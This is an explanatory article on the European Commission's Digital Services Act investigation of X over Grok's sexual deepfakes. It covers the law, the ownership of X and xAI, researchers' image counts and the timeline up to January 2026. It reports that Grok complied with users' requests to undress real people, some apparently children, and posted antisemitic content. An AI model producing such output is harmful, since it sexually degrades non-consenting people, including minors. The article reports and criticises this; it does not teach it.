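# The European Commission's Digital Services Act investigation of X over Grok's sexual deepfakes

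## Grok, X and the Digital Services Act

Grok is an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot and image generator that the American company xAI has built into the social network X, formerly Twitter. Elon Musk controls both xAI and X. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok on X to make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual or undressed images of real people, made with AI and without their consent. Most of the requests targeted women and girls, and some of the images showed children. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions on its platform in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender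 systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) described it as a stress test for the law.

### What Grok is and where people use it

xAI released Grok in November 2023 as a text chatbot for paying subscribers of X, and brought it to the EU in May 2024. Pictures came later. In August 2024 the company added image generation, at first with a model from another developer, Black Forest Labs, and from December 2024 with one of its own. In March 2025 it added editing: a user could upload a photo, describe a change and get back an altered version.

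People reach Grok in three main ways. On X, they can mention @grok in a post or reply, and it answers publicly in the same thread. They can also talk to the chatbot separately in X's Grok tab. Outside X, they can use the Grok app and website, which xAI opened to users worldwide in January 2025. Vergnolle, who examined the legal and technical ties between Grok and X, also counts three variants and concludes that Grok is not a single, uniform service. The Commission said in a January 2026 press release that X had deployed Grok "in various ways" since 2024, including tools for generating text and images and for adding context to users' posts. X had also just announced that it would switch its recommender system, which chooses the posts each user sees, to one based on Grok.

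These forms differ in who sees the result. In the tab or the app, a generated image goes to the person who asked for it, who has to take a further step to publish it. When @grok replies publicly, the image appears on X as soon as Grok produces it, in a thread that the person in the photo and her followers may well be reading.

The case centres on a feature X introduced in late December 2025, which let users edit pictures on the platform with Grok. People had been able to upload photos for editing since March, but now they could start from a picture somebody else had posted. They typed an instruction in ordinary words and Grok returned the altered image. Neither the person in the photo nor the person who had posted it had to agree. The tool had many harmless uses and AI photo editing was not new, but X had put the editor, a very large supply of photos of real people and an audience in the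 same place.

### Who owns Grok and X

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following year. He founded xAI in March 2023 as a separate company. Two acquisitions later brought both companies under SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for investors. xAI acquired X Holdings Corp., the social network's parent, with effect from 28 March 2025. SpaceX acquired xAI's parent with effect from 2 February 2026, one week after the Commission had opened its investigation.

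Control did not change in either deal. SpaceX accounted for both as transactions "between entities under common control", and it expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of its votes after it sold shares to the public in June 2026. The AI company was called xAI at the time of the events in this case. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October.

SpaceX reports Grok and X as parts of a single AI business. In its prospectus, it calls X "a foundational distribution and data engine for the AI ecosystem". Companies write such phrases to attract investors, and the phrases do not determine how EU law classifies a service. But they make it hard to describe Grok as an outside product that happens to be available on X.

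The provider of X in the EU is X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), not one of the American companies. The European Commission's list of designated services, updated on 24 July 2026, names XIUC as the provider's main establishment in the EU and Ireland as the responsible member state. The duties discussed below fall on the provider, regardless of which companies own it. In its January press release, the Commission described Grok as a tool "developed by the provider of X", which does not distinguish XIUC from xAI. Whether Grok legally counts as part of X is a separate question, and much of the case depends on it.

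### How the Digital Services Act works

The DSA (Regulation 2022/2065) applies directly in every member state, without national laws to implement it. The EU's legislators signed it on 19 October 2022 and it entered into force on 16 November that year, according to European Sources Online. It began to apply to online intermediaries in general on 17 February 2024, but the largest platforms had to comply sooner.

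The DSA sets out duties in layers. Any company that carries or stores other people's content must meet some basic requirements, such as publishing clear terms of use. Hosting services, which store content for their users, must also give people a way to report illegal material and explain decisions to remove content. The next layer covers online platforms, which Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, defines in *Online platforms* as hosting services that store information and disseminate it to the people who use them. Platforms must, among other things, handle complaints about their moderation and avoid deceptive design. Small firms are exempt from much of this. The biggest services are subject to a further special regime, which the law professor Steve Peers (2026) considers the most prominent part of the DSA.

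The threshold for that regime is 45 million monthly users in the EU, or roughly a tenth of the population. Because it measures reach, it can cover a large online shop but not a small website devoted entirely to sexual deepfakes. The extra duties apply only after the Commission designates a service as a very large online platform (VLOP). It relies on user numbers published by the companies, which must update them at least every six months, according to the European Commission. After designation, a platform has four months to comply.

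The Commission designated X in the first group, on 25 April 2023. X then had 112 million monthly users in the EU, according to *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* (Lacourt, 2024), written for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The full set of duties applied to X from late August 2023, before Grok was publicly available. In the July 2026 list, X had 115.1 million users, about two and a half times the threshold. X reports this number itself, and the Commission publishes it without endorsing the method behind it.

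With designation, X took on obligations that smaller platforms do not have:

- At least once a year it must assess its systemic risks. These are risks in certain categories, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, that stem from the design, functioning or use of the platform.
- It must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it finds.
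- Before it deploys a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, it must carry out an additional, ad hoc assessment.
- It must pay for independent audits, keep a public repository of the advertisements it has shown and give qualifying researchers access to data.

Supervision also differs for VLOPs. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators enforce the DSA against most platforms, each in the country where the provider is established. For X, that authority is Coimisiún na Meán. But only the Commission can enforce the special duties of VLOPs, and it can also act on a VLOP's breaches of the ordinary rules. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings to investigate a suspected breach, national authorities lose their own power to act on it under the DSA. Coimisiún na Meán helped the Commission prepare the Grok investigation and remains associated with it.

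Grok does not appear on the July 2026 list as a separate service. The Commission is investigating X over the Grok functions that X has deployed on its platform. An image that someone makes in the separate Grok app and never posts on X is, at the least, much less relevant to the case than one that @grok publishes in a thread.

When the Commission supervises how a VLOP handles risk, it assesses whether the company studied the danger seriously and whether its countermeasures were good enough, rather than judging individual posts. The DSA contains rules on removing content, but other EU laws and the criminal law of the member states define what is illegal, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the term for sexual images of children. A platform is generally not liable for illegal content its users post as long as it does not know of the content, or acts quickly once it does. Governments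 may not oblige it to monitor everything.

A recent example is the case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), from 3 December, sets out the provisional view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The complaint was that Meta had not sufficiently assessed scammers' recurring tactics, had not put in place measures to detect fake accounts created to post scams in bulk, and had given users inadequate tools for reporting them. The Commission did not base the case on particular advertisements that Meta should have deleted.

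To establish that X broke its duties on systemic risk, the Commission must still show that X's risk assessment or safeguards fell short of what the law requires. One sexual deepfake left online would not prove this, and X could still be in breach even if it deleted every image afterwards. The images are evidence that a risk existed and of how serious it was. The Commission wrote in January 2026 that the risks "seem to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to serious harm.

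### The proceedings already open against X

X had been under investigation for two years by then. The Commission sent it a first request for information on 12 October 2023, partly about illegal content relating to the Hamas attacks on Israel. On 18 December 2023, after reading X's first risk assessment, its transparency report and its replies to questions, the Commission opened formal proceedings, the first against any company under the DSA. Its announcement, reproduced in CDE Almería's *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, set out four areas. The first was illegal content, including the system for users to report it and the staff and other resources X devoted to moderation. The second was information manipulation, particularly whether Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write for one another's posts, worked well enough in the EU. The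 third was transparency towards researchers and about advertising. The fourth was the blue checkmark, which X had begun to sell and which the Commission suspected was misleading users.

On 12 July 2024 the European Commission (2024) issued preliminary findings, its written provisional view that a platform has broken the law, on X's checkmark, advertising repository and data access for researchers. It continued to investigate illegal content and information manipulation. In January 2025 it ordered X to preserve internal documents and requested access to some of its technical interfaces. On 5 December 2025 it decided that X had broken the DSA on the three issues in the preliminary findings and fined it €120 million. Pingen (2026) identifies this as the first non-compliance decision under the DSA.

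| Part of the December 2023 case | Position on 26 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| System for reporting illegal content | Open |
| Measures against illegal content, such as terrorist material | Open |
| Risks from recommender systems | Open, and extended that day |
| Information manipulation, including Community Notes | Open in July 2024; not listed separately in January 2026 |
| Blue checkmark | Breach found in December 2025 |
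| Advertising repository | Breach found in December 2025 |
| Researchers' access to data | Breach found in December 2025 |

The Commission settled the more self-contained parts of the case first. Officials can inspect an advertising repository and see whether it works. The suspicions about Grok take longer to investigate because officials must judge whether X has done enough about illegal content, which means weighing its internal assessments, its staffing and the effect of its measures. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

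By January 2026 the Commission counted X's recommender systems as part of the case it had announced in December 2023, although they were not among the four areas listed in that announcement. That month it widened this part of the case to cover all the systemic risks of the recommender systems, including the planned switch to Grok. It also opened a new investigation into the sexual deepfakes, alongside the existing one.

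## How many sexual images Grok made, and how they were counted

The most widely quoted figures for the Grok episode are three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. They come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. CCDH published them on 22 January 2026, four days before the Commission opened its investigation. It estimated the figures by examining 20,000 images and scaling up. Journalists and other researchers took their own samples and got different numbers, mostly because they counted different things.

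### Scaling up from 20,000 images

CCDH drew its sample at random from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini model to classify each image by whether it was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and how old the people in it looked. CCDH then manually checked every image of a child to confirm that the subject was clearly a minor, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026).

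The definition of "sexualised" was broad, covering anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual, according to the New York Times journalists Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. A Grok picture of Musk in a bikini, which he shared on 31 December, would meet this definition even though he did not object to it.

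The results table, which appears in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, gives enough numbers to repeat the calculation. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images:

- 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 64.975% of the sample
- 64.975% of 4.621 million images ≈ 3.002 million

CCDH's own result was 3,002,712. (The total of 4.6 million is rounded; the published estimates imply about 4.621 million.) For children the steps are the same, but they start from only 101 images:

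- 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505% of the sample
- 0.505% of 4.621 million images ≈ 23,300

The published estimate was 23,338 sexualised images of children. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so ten more pictures of children in the sample would have added about 2,300 to the estimate. A different random sample of 20,000 could easily have contained ten more or ten fewer. On standard statistical assumptions, the 95% margin of error runs from about 19,000 to 28,000, or roughly 20% either way. For the estimate of three million, the same margin is about 1%. The much-repeated rate of one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds was calculated by spreading the 23,338 evenly over eleven days.

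These margins cover only sampling error. They don't account for mistakes by the model, which had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the share of flagged images that were correct with the share of true cases the model found. Checking by hand catches adults whom the model mistook for children, but not children whom it mistook for adults. A 17-year-old who looks 20 would also not count as "clearly" a minor. Both problems would make the estimate too low, while adults who look very young could make it too high. CCDH also excluded about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, mostly in the style of anime, from the 23,338.

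### Three other counts

Conger and her colleagues published their own analysis on the same day as CCDH. They took the number of images from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before, a fourteenfold rise. The journalists ran 525,000 of the images, from 1 to 7 January, through two AI models, one to identify images containing women and the other to identify sexual images. They reviewed a selection by hand to check the models. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, and called this estimate conservative.

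The estimates of 1.8 million and three million are closer than they look, because CCDH's three million included men and children and covered two more days. For women alone, CCDH's estimate was almost two million, according to The Independent. The two teams used different samples and models but reached similar figures for women, the one group both had measured. That agreement is useful because CCDH has been in a legal dispute with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over how it had collected data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

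The earliest large count was *Grok Unleashed*, by Bouchaud (2026) of AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris. On 2 January, Bouchaud gathered 20,000 images that @grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model recorded whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. Someone was in minimal attire in 53% of the images, and 81% of the people in them appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Bouchaud did not claim the collection was exhaustive or use it to estimate a total.

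About 2% of the images in Bouchaud's sample, or some 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of these people were not in minimal attire. He went through that group by hand and found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. The sampling periods may explain part of the difference, since AI Forensics stopped on 1 January, when the surge had only just begun. AI Forensics also included people who appeared to be 18, and so legal adults, while CCDH counted only people who were clearly under 18.

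Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from @grok over 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reported that the other leading websites for such material together averaged 79 an hour. CCDH's total works out to about 11,400 an hour.

| Count | Period | Material | What counted | Result |
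|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% of images; no total |
| Oh | 5–6 Jan | 24 hours of @grok's posts | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| New York Times | 31 Dec–8 Jan | 525,000 images, from 1–7 Jan | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | About 3 million |

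Later academic work does not seem to have added a new count. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI "nudification" on the forum 4chan, cites CCDH's report.

### Public replies and everything else

Three of these counts cover images that the @grok account posted publicly, and CCDH's total is so close to Tweet Binder's that it probably covers the same posts. Grok made far more images than these. In January Musk said that its image feature had produced 5.5 billion images in 30 days, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). If he was right, Grok's daily output was more than 400 times the daily number of images CCDH sampled from. Nobody outside the company knows what share of the rest was sexual.

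Researchers can see few of the images Grok makes outside public threads. Other people can open them only if the user shares a link, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which gives the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law. The material outsiders have seen is more explicit than Grok's public replies. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of the content in 2,000 conversations with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity. But people who share links to such material are hardly typical users, so this is weak evidence about private use as a whole.

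Some images made outside the public threads matter to the case against X because they ended up on the platform. The "Edit Image" button on X sent users to Grok's website, where they made the altered picture and could then post it on X themselves. Counts of what @grok posted miss these images, so the published totals are too low in this respect.

The figures may be too high as a measure of abuse. CCDH did not look at users' prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell whether Grok had edited a real picture or invented one, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person in it had agreed. The "three million sexualised images" may therefore not all be sexual deepfakes.

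Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok, which fills some of this gap. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. At least a quarter of all the mentions were requests for an image, and common words in these requests were "her", "remove" and "bikini". In several cases a teenager had posted her own photo with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and men then told Grok to put her in a bikini or worse. The percentages cover every kind of mention, including ordinary questions, so they don't show what share of the images were made without consent, but they make it unlikely that most of the women had asked for these pictures.

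### Victims, viewers and the EU

No study counted the people in Grok's images. Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego have made such a count for Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual images, and found that it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok's three million images could show a very large number of women once or twice each, or a smaller number whom users targeted repeatedly. Public figures appeared in only 6% of AI Forensics' sample, which suggests that most of the people depicted were ordinary users or minor influencers.

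No one sorted the images by country either, which is a gap for a case under EU law. The posts that mentioned @grok were overwhelmingly in English, with Spanish, Portuguese and French among the next most common languages, but language is a poor guide to where a person lives. CCDH identified Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in the sexualised images. Irish police had 244 open investigations into Grok images by early March 2026, around half of them related to child sexual abuse material. Both findings show that the harm reached the EU, but not how much of it occurred there.

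It is also unclear how many people saw the images. An image that X removed within minutes counts the same as one that stayed up for weeks. On 15 January, about 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample (29%) were still public on X. Red Hot Cyber reports that some of those X had taken down could still be opened through a direct link.

Better numbers would have to come from the companies. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for a breakdown of harmful deepfakes, X said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for the separate app and website. X's figure depends on who complained, so it doesn't show how many such posts there were. The German organisation AlgorithmWatch complains in *Sexualized images on X* (Marsh) that X blocked its research into such images. The Commission had already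 found in December 2025 that X was breaking the rules on researchers' access to data.

The number of images could also affect how much Musk's companies have to pay. Virginia sued them in November 2026 under its consumer protection law and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations still to be proven, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

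### Why the Commission wrote "may amount to"

In its January press release, the Commission referred to content that "may amount to" child sexual abuse material (CSAM). CCDH's 23,000 images are sexualised pictures of people who look like children, which is a broader category than the legal one of CSAM. The 2011 EU directive then in force required member states to criminalise realistic artificial images of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. National laws can go further. One of CCDH's examples was a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had altered to put her in a bikini. The picture is plainly abusive, but it might not meet the directive's definition.

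In January, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", while CCDH estimated that Grok had generated 23,000 sexualised images of children. Sexualised images can include children in bikinis, who are not naked, so Musk's statement, even if true, did not rebut the estimate.

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, compared some images with a legal standard. In the first week of January, the public sent them reports of Grok images of children, but none of the images crossed the threshold for illegal content, according to Carroll's *Illegal child abuse material generated by X's artificial intelligence Grok* (2026) for Sky News. The analysts then found topless and sexualised images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, where users boasted of having made them with Grok. The foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse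 imagery, watchdog says* (2026) states that these images would be CSAM under UK law. The foundation had found nothing so clearly illegal from Grok on X itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). This was the position after about a week, under British law and based partly on public reports, so it does not rule out CSAM on X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada later concluded that such material had been present on the companies' platforms, which the companies did not deny, but took no position on the amount.

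CCDH could not have established whether the images were CSAM, since its researchers took steps to avoid viewing such material. Vergnolle nevertheless cited CCDH in December 2026 when writing that Grok had generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. This overstates CCDH's estimate, because 23,000 was the middle of a range and the count included images of people in bikinis who appeared to be children, which are not necessarily CSAM.

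The Commission's more cautious wording fits the evidence better. A court ultimately decides whether a given image is criminal, and the Commission was only opening an investigation, which does not prejudge the outcome. It can examine how X handled the risk without first proving how many of the 23,000 images were CSAM.

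## From the first warning to the formal opening

The Commission sent X a request for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, according to the January 2026 press release as published by IT-Online. This was months before the sexual deepfakes spread. X introduced the photo-editing feature about three months after the request, and the Commission opened its case a month later.

### Early questions about antisemitic posts

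The September request included questions about antisemitic content that @grok had posted in mid-2025. On 9 July 2025 Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy. He asked her to open a DSA investigation into the posts, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. Ten weeks later the Commission sent X the September request but did not open a case.

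Article 67 of the DSA lets the Commission demand information from a very large online platform before opening formal proceedings. The company must give its account in writing, and officials can later compare that account with what happened. The request is not an accusation and does not require the platform to change anything.

Press reports disagree about when X answered the European Commission's questions about Grok. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (2026) dates the questions about antisemitism to November and X's replies to December. According to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*, the replies arrived in the week of 5 January, and the request followed concerns that Grok had produced content involving Holocaust denial. There may have been two requests, of which the press release mentions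 only the first. In either case, the Commission had answers about Grok by early January. It said in a social media post that it was reviewing X's responses to a "detailed request for information on Grok".

X therefore knew from September that the EU's regulator was looking at Grok and launched the editing feature anyway, which is relevant to a case about how carefully X prepared. But the questions that became public were about antisemitism, so they don't show that the regulator had warned X about Grok being used to undress people in photos.

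### Condemnation, then an order to keep documents

The Commission first condemned the images publicly on 5 January 2026. The week before, Grok had responded to a user's prompt to remove clothing from a picture of a 14-year-old actress, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for technology, told reporters that the Commission was "very seriously looking into this matter". He referred to Grok's "spicy mode", which allows explicit sexual content, and said some of the people in its output looked like children. "This is not spicy. This is illegal. This is appalling. This is disgusting," he said.

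Regnier's remarks committed the Commission to a public position before it had opened an investigation, though he was not using any power under the DSA and his remarks placed no obligation on X. They were also less precise than the Commission's later legal documents. Regnier blamed the "spicy mode", while Dawn's *EU says seriously looking into Musk’s Grok AI over sexual deepfakes* reported that complaints had begun after X rolled out the "edit image" button. He used the word "illegal", while the press release three weeks later said only that some content "may amount to" child sexual abuse material.

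On 8 January the Commission announced a retention order requiring X to preserve all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. Article 72 of the DSA, on monitoring, allows the Commission to impose such an order without opening a case. The new order extended one from January 2025 that covered X's recommender systems. According to CADE, the Commission issued the earlier order after concerns that X was amplifying political content before elections in Germany.

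Regnier described the new order as a message to the platform that "we have doubts about your compliance". Officials needed to be sure the documents would still exist if they asked for them. He also said the order was not a new formal investigation, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. On the same day, AFP's *EU orders Musk's Grok AI to keep data after nudes outcry* (2026) quoted him as saying "compliance with EU law is not an option. It's an obligation."

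The order barred X from deleting documents but did not require it to hand any to the Commission. This matters in a case about risk assessment because the best evidence is probably inside the company, in records of what staff knew about the editing feature, what tests they ran and who approved the launch. Outsiders can't reconstruct those decisions by counting the images on X.

After the investigation opened, Virkkunen gave a different date for the order. She told Euronews, in *EU Commissioner Virkkunen urges US to respect EU digital rules* (2026), that the Commission had decided "already before Christmas" that X must keep its documents on Grok. GDN Online had reported on 8 January that the Commission had "now decided" to extend the earlier order. Virkkunen may have been thinking of the 2025 order, or of an internal decision made before the announcement. If her date is right, the Commission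 moved to secure the documents before most of the sexual images existed, and so probably for another reason, such as the antisemitic posts.

X responded to the outcry by limiting the image feature to paying subscribers, but Regnier said this did not end the matter. By 12 January, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had also warned, "If they don't act, we will," according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission President criticises X over spread of deepfakes*.

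### Pressure from the European Parliament

The European Parliament cannot open a DSA case or order the Commission to open one, but its members can question commissioners in public and make inaction embarrassing. On 7 January, the day before the Commission announced the retention order, more than 30 MEPs from the liberal Renew group wrote to von der Leyen to call for a DSA investigation. One of them, Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, argued that the Commission already had the means to start formal proceedings immediately, according to Rolland-Calligaro (2026), in *Grok’s AI porn must stop*.

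On 16 January Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP, criticised the Commission for failing to act decisively. He wanted it to suspend Grok temporarily in the EU and asked whether the AI Act, the EU's separate law on artificial intelligence, banned the conduct or should ban it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU lawmaker slams European Commission's inaction over Grok’s illegal nudity*). More than 50 lawmakers also asked the Commission whether apps that create nude images were already illegal (IAPP, *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*).

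In a letter of 19 January, 54 MEPs called for public funding for European alternatives to X. They also wanted the Commission and national governments to stop communicating on X, where, they wrote, women could not take part without risking "image-based sexual violence". Neither of these main demands was about the DSA. Brussels Signal's *MEPs want independent EU social media to counter X after Grok scandal* (2026) described the signatories as left-wing and liberal, but they also included members of the centre-right European People's Party, according to Greens/EFA's press release *Grok/AI* (2026).

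By then, Parliament had added a debate on the deepfakes to its session of 20 January, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to send firm message in face of sexual deepfakes*. Parliament's preview, *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026), said members would probably call for "stronger and faster enforcement" of existing law.

*Deepfakes on X* (Pascarella, 2026) reports that Virkkunen, speaking for the Commission, told MEPs that the feature was "unacceptable", that the Commission had asked X to remove it, and that officials were assessing other ways X might be violating the DSA. Six days later the Commission was still describing binding interim measures as something it might impose, so this was a request rather than an order. Virkkunen also agreed, according to Brussels Signal, that deepfakes were a form of "digital violence", and called for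 stronger enforcement of existing rules. She was more tentative about new rules, saying that the Commission would consider "whether explicit prohibitions are needed in the AI Act".

Speakers from the centre-right and the Socialists wanted the Commission to be firmer. Virginie Joron of the right-wing Patriots agreed that minors needed protection but objected to banning a tool. Alexandra Geese, a Green MEP who had helped start the letter of the 54, said the abuse was still going on.

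It is hard to tell how much this pressure influenced the Commission. It had been collecting information on Grok since September, so MEPs were asking it to speed up an inquiry that had already begun, and it was probably already preparing the retention order when the first letter arrived. On 23 January, three days after the debate, a Commission spokesperson said a decision on whether to open an investigation could come as soon as the following week (Newman, 2026, *Musk’s Grok to learn next week about EU decision*).

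### What the Commission opened on 26 January

The decision came the next Monday. Article 66 of the DSA allows the Commission to open formal proceedings against a very large online platform that it suspects of a breach. The Commission used this power to start a new case about Grok, and it also extended the case it had opened against X in December 2023.

The new case concerns the deployment of "Grok's functionalities" into X in the EU. The European Commission named three kinds of systemic risk that X may have failed to assess and reduce properly:

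- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence
- serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being

It is also examining whether X sent it an ad hoc risk assessment before deploying the functions.

Sexual deepfakes are the Commission's example of illegal content and clearly the reason for the case. But its scope extends beyond the "edit image" button and beyond images. The wording seems broad enough to cover text replies from @grok that spread illegal content. The press release mentions the antisemitic posts only as background, so it is unclear whether they will affect the final decision.

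The extended case covers the risks of X's recommender systems, including the planned switch to one based on Grok. The sexual images could be relevant, for instance if the system promoted them, but the case doesn't depend on them, because a recommender system can also cause harm by spreading posts that people wrote without help from AI.

| | New case | Extension of the 2023 case |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's role | Makes and alters content, and answers users | Helps choose which posts users see |
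| Main question | Did X manage the risks of putting Grok's functions on the platform? | Has X managed all the risks of its recommender systems? |
| Connection to the sexual deepfakes | Direct | Possible, but not required |

The Commission could find against X on one of these questions and not the other. Its December 2025 fine had already covered only some of the issues in the 2023 case.

Opening the proceedings allowed the Commission to move towards a non-compliance decision, accept binding commitments from X or impose interim measures, but it did not immediately require X to change anything. The Commission said it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". X had already made some adjustments. A senior Commission official welcomed them but told reporters that they did not address all the issues and systemic risks, according to The Express Tribune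 (2026).

AFP's *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026) quotes von der Leyen as saying that Europe would not tolerate "digital undressing of women and children". Virkkunen called sexual deepfakes "a violent, unacceptable form of degradation" and said the investigation would determine whether X had met its legal obligations or had treated the rights of Europeans, including women and children, as "collateral damage of its service". Regnier had called the output illegal three weeks earlier, but that did not settle whether X had met its obligations, because illegal images can appear on a platform that has met its duties on systemic risk.

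### What Virkkunen said the case was about

Virkkunen gave Euronews two interviews that week. On its morning programme on 27 January, she said that platforms had "very clear obligations" and needed practices to keep illegal content from spreading (Armangau and Mc Mahon, 2026, *Virkkunen warns X of ‘clear obligations’ amid EU investigation into Grok*). X had by then modified Grok's image feature, but she said the Commission was also analysing other risks from Grok because it was "now more and more integrated into X services". X therefore could not expect to end the case just by fixing the image feature. She also said that X had been "in dialogue" with Commission officials, despite Musk's public attacks on EU regulation.

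In the longer Euronews interview, she said the recommender systems were included because X had told the Commission it was integrating Grok more deeply into them, and officials needed to examine the effects. Her examples of the risks platforms must assess were those to people's well-being, democratic debate and elections. Only well-being has much to do with undressed photos, so her answer fits the extended case better than the new one.

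She also said that the Commission had investigations open against ten platforms and that the same rules applied to European, Asian and American companies. The Commission would collect evidence from X, possibly through interviews, before moving to preliminary findings. It would then either adopt a non-compliance decision or accept commitments from X to change its behaviour and the platform's design. She gave no dates for these steps.

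### Whether the Commission acted too late

Geese welcomed the investigation on the day it opened but said that it "comes too late", according to Greens/EFA's *DSA* (2026). She later explained the delay to the German broadcaster DW: "There was a lot of fear about the reaction from the US administration" (*Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?*, 2026). DW also cited a report by the newspaper Handelsblatt that von der Leyen's office had delayed opening the investigation because of a dispute with the United States over tariffs and Greenland. DW's summary of the report doesn't include a named source or the length of the delay, so the claim is hard to check.

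The claim is plausible, partly because the Commission had faced a similar one before. In July 2025, The Irish Times' *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk's X amid US trade talks* reported that the older case against X had stalled, and Brussels officials said that the trade talks made every decision related to the US politically sensitive. The EU replied that its investigations were continuing and were unrelated to the tariff talks, according to STOL's *EU verzögert wegen US-Zollgesprächen Ermittlungen gegen Kurznachrichtendienst X*. The Commission fined X five months later.

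That denial concerned the 2023 case, so it does not address the Handelsblatt report. DW's article contains no response from the Commission about Grok. When Euronews asked Virkkunen on 27 January about American pressure to roll back digital rules, she defended the rules as "very important for Europeans", but that defence did not address when the case should have started. In December 2026 Vergnolle was still describing intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to scale back their enforcement of the DSA.

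The dates support the critics only in part. The Commission opened the case 21 days after Regnier first condemned the images. In 2023 it took 67 days to go from its first request for information to formal proceedings against X. By that standard it moved quickly in January 2026, even if von der Leyen's office did hold the decision back for some days. The Commission looks much slower counting from its first known questions about Grok, 129 days before the opening, or from Poland's letter, 201 days before. If it had done as Poland asked, an investigation of Grok would already have been under way when X launched the photo editor. That might have made X more careful, although the investigation open since 2023 did not stop X from launching the editor.

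A delay in mid-January would not have affected most of the images that researchers counted, because their samples ended by 8 January, but it could have mattered to people whose photos users altered afterwards. The Commission can impose interim measures only once proceedings are open, so the delay also postponed the point at which it could order X to switch the feature off. On 26 January the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre's *Statement re EU Commission investigation into X and Grok AI* (2026) called for immediate measures against X and Grok, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

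## The duty to assess Grok's risks before deployment

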